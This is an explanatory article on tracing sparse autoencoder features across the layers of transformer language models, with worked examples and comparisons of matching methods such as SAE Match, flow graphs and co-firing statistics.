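# Tracing a Neural Network's Representations from Layer to Layer with Feature Dictionaries

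## Background: layers, features and dictionaries

A feature dictionary is a learned list of directions used to break a neural network's internal activity at one layer into a few recognisable parts. In a language model, one entry may respond to apostrophes, another to closing brackets, and another to Brexit. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, build a dictionary for every layer of a model, then try to link the entries into a map from the input text to the predicted next word. Early work in 2023 used language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. By 2026, public dictionaries were available for every layer of models with about 30 billion parameters.

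Linking features across layers is a separate problem because each dictionary describes only its own layer. A model with 40 layers yields 40 separate lists of features, and the usual training does not match entries in one list to entries in the next.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in an embedding table. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

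A layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention block moves information between tokens. For example, to predict "Tom" after "Ann and Tom went to the shop, and Ann gave a drink to", a model needs attention to carry the name to the last token. The MLP then transforms each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. The entries between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, an output matrix called the unembedding turns each token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

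Both blocks add their output to the running vector. If h₅ is a token's vector after layer 5, and a₆ and m₆ are the outputs of layer 6's attention block and MLP for that token, then

h₆ = h₅ + a₆ + m₆

and, working back to the embedding h₀,

h₆ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₆ + m₆).

These formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also omits it, on the grounds that neighbouring weights can absorb most of its effect.

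*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that, because of this sum, whatever one layer adds stays in the vector until a later layer cancels it, so the output of layer 2 can reach layer 20 unchanged. Neighbouring layers can therefore have much in common, which is the main reason to expect that a feature found at layer 5 might also appear at layer 6. But h₆ is a single list of numbers, and we cannot tell from it alone which block supplied which part.

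### Why single neurons are hard to read

There is little reason to interpret each number in a residual stream vector separately, because one could rotate every vector in the stream, rotate the matrices that read and write it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour but different coordinates. Interpreting the MLP's neurons individually is easier to justify, since the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

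In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that the single coordinate that best tracked apostrophes in a Pythia model's residual stream represented different things at different activation strengths. A direction from their learned dictionary fired mostly on apostrophes, and at high strengths almost only on them. Removing that direction from the vector reduced the model's prediction of "s", the usual continuation in words like "let's", more than any other prediction.

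The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. A space with n dimensions can have only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can use these directions to represent more concepts, but this causes interference, where the presence of one concept looks like a faint presence of others.

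In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this happening in a small network. They trained it to compress five input properties of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them through a nonlinear step. When all five properties were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare properties seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and the benefit of storing more of them outweighs the interference.

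Large models could clearly benefit from superposition too. According to the 2021 paper, the first half of a 50-layer transformer contains about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Still, superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. The success of these methods is therefore weak evidence for superposition, the hypothesis that motivated them.

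### The sparse autoencoder

Suppose that each activation vector really is a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list. Given enough vectors, one might recover the list. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation vector from a few active features. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write it as two steps. In simplified notation, for an activation x,

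f = σ(E x + b)  (encoder)

x̂ = D f + c  (decoder).

Each row of the encoder matrix E is the direction that detects one feature. The list f holds the feature activations, most of which are zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. The terms b and c are learned offsets. There are commonly 8 to 32 times as many features as dimensions. Lieberum and colleagues call the dictionary's features "latents" to distinguish them from any features the language model itself may use. Most other authors call both "features", which makes it easy to forget that the language model's own features are conjectural.

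The function σ makes the list sparse, and three versions are in common use.

ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. This does not produce enough zeros, so the training loss includes a penalty on the total activation:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … ).

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually fix the decoder directions at length one, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. The penalty also lowers the activations of features that should be active, an effect called shrinkage.

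TopK keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI adopted it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) because it needs no sparsity penalty and lets the experimenter set the number of active features directly. Every token then gets the same number of active features, however simple or complicated it is.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged, and zeroes everything below. Training penalizes the count of active features, so the count can vary from token to token. Because the count changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, and training uses an approximate one instead.

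All three can leave dead features, entries that stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die without countermeasures. With better initialization and an extra loss term, they reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features.

### An example in two dimensions

Take activations with two numbers and a dictionary with three directions of length one:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

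If the encoder uses the same directions with no offsets, and the activation is x = (3, 4), then the encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and gets 3, 4 and 5.

Plain ReLU keeps all three activations, so the decoder returns 3d₁ + 4d₂ + 5d₃ = (6, 8), twice the correct output. Training would have to change the encoder so that some of the features were inactive on this input. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the activation of 5, and 5d₃ = (3, 4) is exact. JumpReLU with thresholds of 4.5 gives the same result.

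A second exact answer is 3d₁ + 4d₂. Its ReLU penalty with λ = 1 is 7, compared with 5 for d₃ alone, and a penalty that counts active features gives 2 compared with 1. Both penalties therefore favor d₃. If the network had stored two separate concepts there, at strengths 3 and 4, the dictionary would represent them as one merged concept. Lieberum and colleagues list this among the open problems, noting that SAEs in toy settings do learn spurious combinations of independent features because the combinations are sparser.

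The example also shows shrinkage. With λ = 1 and only feature 3 active at strength a, the loss is (5 − a)² + a, which is smallest at a = 4.5. The reconstruction is then (2.7, 3.6), which has the right direction but is 10% too short.

Let x = (3, 1). The encoder's values are 3, 1 and 2.6. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the first feature and reconstructs x as (3, 0), a squared error of 1. With k = 2, the reconstruction is 3d₁ + 2.6d₃ = (4.56, 2.08), and the squared error rises to 3.6 because directions 1 and 3 overlap and the encoder counts the same content twice. This interference is why trained SAEs do better when their encoder directions differ from their decoder directions.

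### How researchers score a dictionary

Almost every paper reports L0, the average number of active features per token, which is typically between 10 and 150 in the public dictionaries.

Variance explained compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the activations. It is one minus the ratio of the average ‖x − x̂‖² to the average squared distance of x from the mean activation. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) instead divides by ‖x‖² without subtracting the mean, which gives a higher score whenever the mean is far from zero, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for Gemma Scope.

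Even with an agreed definition, the fraction of variance explained can badly mislead. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a single direction carried 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models, because of a few enormous values at particular coordinates and tokens. An SAE that reconstructs this direction can get a nearly perfect score without capturing anything else. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, the error on everything else is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Released dictionaries are less affected, since many suites normalise activations or drop the tokens with extreme values, but in Gemma Scope 2 the error outside that direction was still about 2.1 times the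 reported one.

The third measure is closer to what researchers care about. They run the language model, replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, let the remaining layers run, and record how much worse the model's next-token predictions become (the rise in its loss). In He and colleagues' example, using the wider dictionary's reconstruction at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss by 0.162. Such figures are hard to judge by themselves, so Gao and colleagues expressed theirs in terms of training compute. With their 16-million-feature dictionary inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older scale, which sets zero at the loss from deleting the activation altogether. Almost any reconstruction looks good on that scale, because deleting the residual stream damages the model's predictions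 so badly.

None of the three metrics measures whether the features are the right ones. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with a direction for every possible activation would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active feature but explain nothing.

### One dictionary for each layer

To cover a whole model, a team runs a large body of text through it, saves the activation vectors at every layer, and trains a separate SAE on each layer's vectors. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes each SAE as a feature basis for one layer of one model. Vector lengths can vary by orders of magnitude between layers, so researchers rescale them. They also shuffle the vectors and often discard the outliers concentrated at the first token.

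The main obstacle is scale. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Activations from 8 billion tokens at a single site in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes, and the project stored about 20 pebibytes in all. The project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3.

Each of these SAEs starts from its own random values and learns only from its own layer's activations. The numbering of its features carries no information. Swapping features 512 and 9,000 in a trained dictionary, by exchanging the two rows of E, the two entries of b and the two columns of D, leaves the reconstruction of every input and the loss unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call the ordering arbitrary. Feature 512 at layer 5 might respond to apostrophes and feature 512 at layer 6 to court cases. The layer-6 apostrophe feature,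 if there is one, would then have a different number and may point in a somewhat different direction.

Matching features by brute force between two neighbouring dictionaries of 16,384 features each means comparing about 268 million pairs. Lieberum and colleagues (2024) listed matching persistent features across adjacent layers as an open problem, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues listed it again in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

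### The public suites

Few groups outside large companies can afford this training, so most work on layer-by-layer maps uses dictionaries that somebody else has released.

| Suite | Language models | Layers | Features per dictionary | Sparsifying function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; part of 27B | All 26 and all 42; three of 46 | 16K and 65K at every layer of 2B; 16K and 131K at every layer of 9B; up to 1M at selected layers | JumpReLU |
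| Llama Scope (He and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | All 32 | 32K and 128K | TopK, converted to JumpReLU after training |
| Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall and colleagues) | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | All | 16K and 256K at every layer; up to 1M at four layers per model | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope (Qwen Team) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All (24 to 64) | 32K to 128K | TopK |

The first three suites offer dictionaries for a layer's attention output, its MLP output and the residual stream after both. Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions and two widths. The dictionaries at the fourth position are transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. Qwen-Scope covers the residual stream only. Most of the suites cover base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. Gemma Scope 2 adds a version of every dictionary for the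 chat models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides dictionaries for chat versions of Qwen3, at every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models and at layers 0 to 8 of the 8B model.

Gemma Scope 2 also goes further than the other suites in linking layers. It includes transcoders for every layer, crosscoders (dictionaries that read and rebuild several layers at once) for four layers of each model, and transcoders that span all layers for the two smallest models. This emphasis reflects a change of mind at Google DeepMind, where the team mentions in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs. McDougall and colleagues list large-scale analysis of how features interact among their main interests.

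### Three separate questions

A stack of dictionaries raises three questions that are easy to confuse: what the network represents at a given layer, which features at two layers correspond, and which features cause which others.

Whether two features correspond is a separate question from whether one depends on the other. Suppose the dictionaries at layers 5 and 6 each contain a feature that fires on apostrophes, with similar directions. These features correspond by any reasonable standard, but layer 6 may have done nothing with apostrophes, since the running vector would have carried the information past it anyway. Suppose layer 6 also has a feature for "the next letter is probably s". It points in another direction and fires on different tokens, so a search for counterparts would never pair it with the apostrophe feature at layer 5. It may still depend entirely on that feature. One way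 to find out is to remove the apostrophe feature at layer 5 and see whether the prediction feature at layer 6 stops firing.

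## Matching features between separately trained dictionaries

Once a team has trained a dictionary for every layer, it can match features across layers in two ways. It can compare the dictionaries' weights, usually the decoder directions, as in SAE Match (2024) and flow graphs (2025). This requires no text. It can also run text through the model and compare the tokens on which features fire, as in co-firing graphs (2024).

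### Why directions and firing can disagree

The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, their dot product after scaling both to length one. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. But the encoder determines when a feature fires, so two features can have the same decoder direction and never fire together.

Suppose a token's vector is (w, c), where w measures the presence of the word "evidence" and c is positive in legal text and negative in scientific text. Layer 6 leaves both numbers unchanged. Feature A, from the layer-5 dictionary, has encoder direction (0.5, 0.75), and feature B, from the layer-6 dictionary, has (0.5, −0.75). Both have decoder direction (1, 0), use plain ReLU and have no offsets.

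| Token | Vector at both layers | Activation of A | Activation of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "evidence" in a court report | (3, 2) | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 |
| "evidence" in a physics paper | (3, −2) | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 |

The cosine similarity of the decoder directions is 1, but A fires only in the court report and B only in the physics paper. (Other features in each dictionary would have to reconstruct c.)

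For the reverse case, suppose three tokens have the vectors (2, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 0) after layer 5. The MLP in layer 6 copies the first number into the second position, giving (2, 2), (5, 5) and (0, 0). Feature C at layer 5 has (1, 0) as both its encoder and decoder direction, and feature D at layer 6 has (0, 1) as both. Each feature has activations of 2, 5 and 0 on the three tokens, so their activations are perfectly correlated, but the cosine similarity between their directions is 0.

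Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that, even with perfect reconstruction, two features can have identical directions but never activate on the same token, or have perpendicular directions but identical activations.

Trained dictionaries have the same problem. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an SAE can learn a correct decoder direction whose matching encoder row almost never passes the TopK step, because other features have larger values. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) compares snapshots of one Pythia-160M SAE taken during training. The best-matched decoder directions in consecutive snapshots had cosines between 0.98 and 1.00, but the paper warns that cosines this high can occur even when the activation patterns are unrelated. Decoder directions change little during training, so even the random starting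 dictionary and the finished one had a matched cosine of 0.895.

### SAE Match: one partner for every feature

As the numbering of features is arbitrary, two neighbouring dictionaries might contain much the same features in a different order. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, set out to find the reordering. Their method, SAE Match, pairs every feature in one dictionary with exactly one feature in the other, and chooses the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between the paired weights. If uᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i at one layer, and v_π(i) is that of its partner at the other, the objective for the decoders is to

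minimise Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − v_π(i)‖²

over all one-to-one pairings π. Each term expands to ‖uᵢ‖² + ‖v_π(i)‖² − 2 uᵢ · v_π(i). The squared lengths add up to the same total under every pairing, so the problem is equivalent to maximising the sum of the dot products uᵢ · v_π(i). This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly without trying every pairing. Balagansky and colleagues included the encoder weights in the distance as well. Decoder weights alone did about as well, and encoder weights alone did much worse.

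Decoder directions usually have length one, so they contain no information about how strongly a feature tends to be active. In Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries, some of that information is in the thresholds, which grow with depth as the residual stream vectors get longer. Folding moves each threshold θ into the weights without changing the SAE's output. It divides the feature's encoder row and offset by θ, multiplies its decoder direction by θ, and sets the threshold to 1. For example, a feature with a threshold of 2, an encoder value of 3 and decoder direction u adds 3u to the reconstruction before folding. After folding, its encoder value is 1.5, which is still above the threshold, and it adds 1.5 × 2u = 3u.

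The matching can change, however. With folded decoders, the sum to maximise is

Σᵢ θᵢ θ′_π(i) cos(uᵢ, v_π(i)),

where θ′ is a threshold in the other dictionary. Pairs with high thresholds count for more, and where the cosines are equal, features with high thresholds go together.

Balagansky and colleagues reported that folding lowered the distance between paired weights. This is weak evidence because they measured both versions on the folded weights, and folded matching minimises that distance. It is more informative that folding increased both the number of pairs that a language model judged to have the same meaning and how often paired features fired together.

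#### The tests on Gemma 2

The main experiments used Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 features at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. Balagansky and colleagues followed 100 features through 16 layers and used GPT-4o mini to compare the text descriptions of the paired features and label each pair "same", "maybe" or "different". This produced about 1,600 ratings per experiment. The descriptions came from the public website Neuronpedia and were written by GPT-4o.

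Pairs with a small distance generally had similar descriptions. For example, Balagansky and colleagues show a layer-19 feature for sports players and their statistics whose partner at layer 20 has nearly the same description. They also show a feature for organisations and research institutions paired with one for installation processes. Mismatches like this are unavoidable because the assignment gives every feature a partner, even when no good one exists. A distance cutoff would remove many of them, but the scale of the distances varies from layer to layer, so each pair of layers would need its own cutoff.

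The judge labelled almost no pairs "same" before about layer 10, but the share rose after that. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the low early share mainly to uneven sparsity. The dictionaries for layers 0 to 5 had on average 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68 active features per token. One-to-one pairing should work poorly if one dictionary uses 125 features to represent what the next represents with 68. When they chose dictionaries with more even counts, the matched features reconstructed the next layer's activations better.

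But this explanation covers only part of the gap. From layer 5 to layer 9 the counts were nearly constant, between 68 and 73, and the judge still found almost no matches. The authors also suggest that early features may be more polysemantic and therefore harder to describe. In support of this, paired features in the early layers sometimes fired together even though their descriptions almost never agreed. Some matches may therefore have been missed because the descriptions were inadequate.

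The authors also tested skipping a layer. They encoded the vector after one layer, moved each activation to the matching feature in the next layer's dictionary, and decoded the result to replace the next layer's output. From layer 10 onwards, this raised the model's loss only slightly. However, encoding and decoding the earlier vector with its own dictionary, without matching features, raised the loss no more. The test therefore shows that paired directions in later layers are nearly interchangeable, but also that one layer changes the vector very little.

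#### Chaining the pairings

Pairings between neighbouring layers can be chained. If feature 512 at layer 5 goes with feature 9,000 at layer 6, which goes with feature 40 at layer 7, then 512 goes with 40. In matrix form, with P as the reordering between two layers,

P(5→7) ≈ P(6→7) P(5→6).

Chaining matches between adjacent layers should help when a direction turns gradually. A direction that rotates by 20 degrees at each layer, always in the same plane, has a cosine of 0.94 with its position one layer earlier but only 0.17 with its position four layers earlier. A chain could follow it where a direct comparison would fail, but one wrong match sends the rest of the chain to another feature.

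Balagansky and colleagues compared direct and chained pairings starting from layers 10, 12 and 20. The judge's similarity ratings fell gradually with distance between layers but remained substantial for about five layers. Chained pairings were adequate for nearby layers but worse than direct pairings for more distant ones.

### Flow graphs: the nearest decoder direction

One-to-one pairing can keep a feature from being matched with the feature most similar to it. Suppose features A1 and A2 have cosines of 0.90 and 0.85 with feature B1, and 0.80 and 0.10 with B2. SAE Match pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, even though A1 is closer to B1, because 0.80 + 0.85 is more than 0.90 + 0.10. If B1 combines A1 and A2, both should be linked to it.

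Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the restriction and linked each feature to the one with the highest cosine similarity, letting several features share a match. They also compared three places where a feature could have come from. For a feature in the residual stream after a layer, they found the closest decoder direction in the dictionary for the previous residual stream, the one for the layer's MLP output, and the one for its attention output. They interpret the three cosines as follows:

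| Cosine with previous residual stream | Cosine with MLP or attention output | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Carried over unchanged |
| High | At least one high | Processed by that block |
| Low | At least one high | Newly created by that block |
| Low | Both low | Unexplained by cosine |

Repeating the search backward through the layers gives a flow graph, which is a possible history of one feature. Laptev and colleagues traced a layer-24 feature for particle physics back to layer 0. The feature descriptions mention particle physics at layer 4 and at most layers from 7 onwards. At layer 17 they shift from measurements and experiments towards theory, and an MLP feature for gauge theories at that layer has a cosine similarity of 0.79 with the residual feature. The layer-0 feature's description concerns neglect or care in family relationships. The search can always find a nearest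 direction, so it continues even after the concept has disappeared.

A feature's label depends on the cutoffs between "high" and "low", which differ by layer. For example, one feature at layer 7 of the same graph had a cosine of 0.30 with the previous residual stream and 0.82 with an MLP feature. The authors class it as "processed", although these values would fit "newly created" in the table.

#### Where features come from at each layer

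To measure how often each origin occurs, Laptev and colleagues took 250 samples each from web text, children's stories, mathematical text and Python code, and chose five tokens per sample. For every active residual feature in Gemma 2 2B, they checked which of its three closest predecessors were active on the same token. A feature counts as coming from the residual stream if only its residual predecessor is active, and as coming "from nowhere" if none of the three is.

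"From nowhere" was the largest group. Both this group and features from the residual stream were especially common in layers 0 to 5. The shares were fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 on, the share from the residual stream rose, while the share from only the MLP peaked around layer 18 and then fell. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar pattern, with breaks after layers 8 and 16, but many more features with active attention predecessors. The authors suspect that their own attention dictionaries for Gemma were poorly trained.

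A feature's origin can vary from token to token. Features that came from attention alone on one token had a 45% chance of also appearing in the combined residual-and-attention group. A flow graph built only from weights shows the same predecessors for every token, so it cannot show this variation.

#### Removing the predecessor

Laptev and colleagues then tested whether the links are causal. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they removed a predecessor's contribution from the activation vector at one token and checked whether the later feature stopped firing. To remove it, they subtracted av, where a is the predecessor's activation and v is its decoder direction. They ran the test on five random tokens from each of 35 texts.

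Removing the best match by cosine similarity switched off the later feature much more often than removing a random one of the five best matches, so the ranking within the top five contains information about causes. For predecessors in the MLP or attention output, removing all five worked about as well as removing the best one. When a feature had active predecessors in both the residual stream and a block, removing one of them had less effect, and switching the feature off usually required removing all of them. Even then, the feature often kept firing, in many cases about as frequently as it stopped, so other causes must have been keeping it active.

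Part of the success follows from the arithmetic of the residual stream. Subtracting av from the vector before a layer also subtracts it from the sum after the layer. The later feature's value therefore falls by a(e · v), where e is its encoder direction, even if the layer computes nothing new. This drop is the right result for a carried-over feature, but it does not show that the layer used the feature in any computation.

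#### Steering at several layers

If a theme has related features at many layers, one could suppress it with many small changes instead of one large one. Laptev and colleagues chose ten features for scientific concepts such as gravity and quantum theory, and used flow graphs to expand the set. They then weakened these features while Gemma 2 2B continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. GPT-4o mini scored the output for coherence and the presence of the theme.

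Weakening features at all layers up to a given one gave better combined scores than weakening them at a single layer or weakening only the original ten features, and the results depended less on the strength of the change. The original set was smaller, so the gain may partly come from changing more features. When the goal was to add a theme, such as weddings or religion, steering at several layers usually made the theme stronger but could make the text less coherent.

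Flow graphs may also help explain odd steering results. Other researchers had found that strongly activating a layer-12 feature for London produced text about fashion and exhibitions. In the feature's flow graph, many descriptions from earlier layers concern fashion, which fits this result, but Laptev and colleagues built the graph after the steering effect was known.

They also compared their method with SAE Match by predicting layer 15's activations from layer 14's dictionary features. Linking features by highest cosine similarity explained more of the variance than any one-to-one pairing. Folding had almost no effect on the pairing unless the encoder offsets were included, which weakens the case for using it to find matches, but rescaling the activations when moving them between dictionaries did help.

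### Co-firing: features active on the same tokens

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared features by counting which ones fire together, rather than by their directions. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with a public dictionary of 24,576 features at each layer. These dictionaries give about 6 billion pairs of features in adjacent layers. They counted a feature as firing if its activation was at least 20% of its maximum.

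Their simplest measure is Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard = (tokens where both features fire) / (tokens where at least one fires).

The Jaccard similarity ranges from 0 for features that never fire together to 1 for features that always do. If the earlier feature fires on 100 tokens, the later one on 80, and both on 60, then there are 120 tokens on which at least one fires, and the Jaccard similarity is 60/120 = 0.5. Two one-sided measures use the same counts. Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's tokens on which the later one also fires, here 60/100 = 0.6. Necessity is the share of the later feature's tokens on which the earlier one also fires, here 60/80 = 0.75. The authors also computed the Pearson correlation, which uses the strength of the activations and is 1 when one feature's activation is an exact increasing linear function of the other's.

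Balcells and colleagues tried cosine similarity, but early results were unpromising. They note that it does not use the data and may fail if the organisation of the residual stream changes with depth. Laptev and colleagues later got useful results from it in Gemma 2, so how well it works probably depends on the model and dictionaries as well as the task.

#### Passed-through features

A feature counts as passing through a layer if at least one feature in the next dictionary has a Pearson correlation of 0.95 or more with it. This cutoff came from reading pairs of feature descriptions and judging whether they meant the same thing. One feature for the word "panic" passed from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 at each step. Features like this probably stay in the residual stream without any layer changing them.

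More than half the features at each layer had no such counterpart, rising to 80% in later layers. In Gemma 2, by contrast, Laptev and colleagues found that carried-over features became more common in later layers. The two results are hard to compare because a correlation of 0.95 is a stricter test than Laptev and colleagues' requirement that the nearest predecessor be active on the same token.

A feature with no counterpart in the next layer's dictionary may still be present in that layer's vector. To check, Balcells and colleagues projected the next layer's reconstruction error onto the directions of the missing features. They found no sign of the features there and suggest that the missing features may have split or merged with others.

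Correlations can also expose bad descriptions. GPT-3.5 had described one layer-0 feature as responding to words about padding or cushioning, but the feature correlated at 0.99 with a layer-1 feature described as responding to flat objects. Both fired on the words "pad" and "pads". A judge that read only the descriptions would probably reject this match. All three reported errors of this kind involve features in layers 0 to 4, which makes it more plausible that poor descriptions hid some of SAE Match's early-layer matches in Gemma 2.

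#### AND, OR and the splitting of "evidence"

High necessity or sufficiency can suggest how features combine. A layer-2 feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer-1 features also fired, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Necessity was at least 0.999 for both. The paper compares this to an AND gate. Two layer-0 features responded to names containing "Life", such as MetLife Stadium. When either fired, a layer-1 feature for the term "Life" almost always fired too. Sufficiency was at least 0.999 for both, which resembles an OR gate.

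However, each of these results establishes only half of a logical gate. High necessity means that the Estonia feature fires only when both earlier features do, but it may not fire every time they do. High sufficiency doesn't rule out the "Life" feature also firing for other reasons. Some apparent OR gates may just be merges. In one, two layer-1 features for current events or states both lead to a layer-2 feature for the word "currently".

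Necessity also helps find splits. A layer-2 feature fired on "evidence" in court cases, scientific data and discussions of economic causes. Later layers had separate features that fired on the word in different contexts, including a layer-4 feature for evidence in court. The team found these links by counting which previous-layer feature fired most often alongside each later one, according to *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, a short summary of the project.

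Suppose a general feature fires on 900 tokens and three specialised features divide them equally. The general feature then has a Jaccard similarity of 300/900, or 0.33, with each specialised feature, so a cutoff of 0.5 would miss all three links. The necessity of the general feature for each specialised one is 1. SAE Match could link the general feature to only one of the three and would match the other two to unrelated features. Searching backward by cosine could find all three links if the specialised features' directions were still close to the general one's.

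Suvorikova and colleagues propose partial matches for such cases. They give each feature a weight based on its average squared activation, then divide that weight among features in the other dictionary to minimise the total mismatch. They compared two dictionaries trained on the same layer of a small story-writing model. On texts about families, 99% of the weight of one feature for words like "mom" and "dad" went to a single counterpart but made up only 55% of that counterpart's weight, a difference that a yes-or-no match would not show.

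#### What co-firing misses

Two features can fire together because both depend on something else. In the example with features C and D, layer 6 copied C's value to produce D. If an earlier feature at layer 3 had instead produced both, with C playing no part in D, the activations would be identical. Counting tokens therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, even with unlimited text.

Balcells and colleagues checked a sample of links by removing the earlier feature and measuring the change in the later one. They added back the SAE's reconstruction error so that it would not affect the result. On average, removal had a larger effect in pairs with higher similarity under all four measures, though the relationship was weakest for Jaccard. The test can miss real causes when either of two earlier features is enough to activate a later one, because removing them one at a time has no effect.

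Rare features are also hard to match by correlating their activations. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of feature pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 10 million tokens, too few for a reliable correlation. Comparing weights avoids this problem.

### How the methods compare

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) introduces a matching method and compares it with SAE Match and highest-cosine matching. The method represents each feature by the tokens that activate it most strongly, weighted by activation. It then takes the model's vectors for both features' tokens from the same layer and calculates the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of vectors into the other. Two features can therefore match without firing on the same tokens, as long as their tokens have similar vectors.

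For each pair of layers, they sampled 100 features and asked a language model whether each feature and its match had similar descriptions. The table gives the percentage of matches that the language model judged similar.

| Model and layers | Highest cosine | SAE Match | Highest cosine, chained | SAE Match, chained | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 66.2 | 55.6 | – | – | 68.2 |
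| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 20.4 | 17.2 | – | – | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 33.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 34.8 |

All the methods were less accurate between distant layers of GPT-2, and chaining matches through the layers in between usually lowered accuracy further. If SAE Match is right 55.6% of the time at each step and errors never cancel, a six-step chain should be right about 3% of the time. The actual figure for layers 5 to 11 was 6.8%. In this test, the errors accumulated along the chain outweighed any benefit from following a direction as it changed from layer to layer.

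The large gap in Gemma probably has to do with the choice of dictionaries. The GPT-2 dictionaries describe the residual stream, where a direction can persist from one layer to the next. The Gemma dictionaries describe MLP outputs, and there is no particular reason for two MLPs to write the same concept in the same direction.

The test also somewhat favors Cao and colleagues' method, because the language model wrote its descriptions from the tokens on which features fired, and their method compares the same information. When they instead substituted matched features into the model being studied and measured its loss, the methods performed almost equally well. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the losses were 3.775 for their method, 3.774 for highest cosine and 3.776 for SAE Match.

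### Similar directions and causal effects

Similar directions can have different effects on the model's output. In an extreme example from Suvorikova and colleagues, the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but if later layers respond only to the second number, adding one direction has exactly the opposite effect of adding the other.

In practice, cosine similarity and causal effect are related. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) examines one important feature at layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B and the most similar features at other layers. Both the cosine similarity and the effect of steering with the similar features tended to shrink with distance from layer 28. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single feature.

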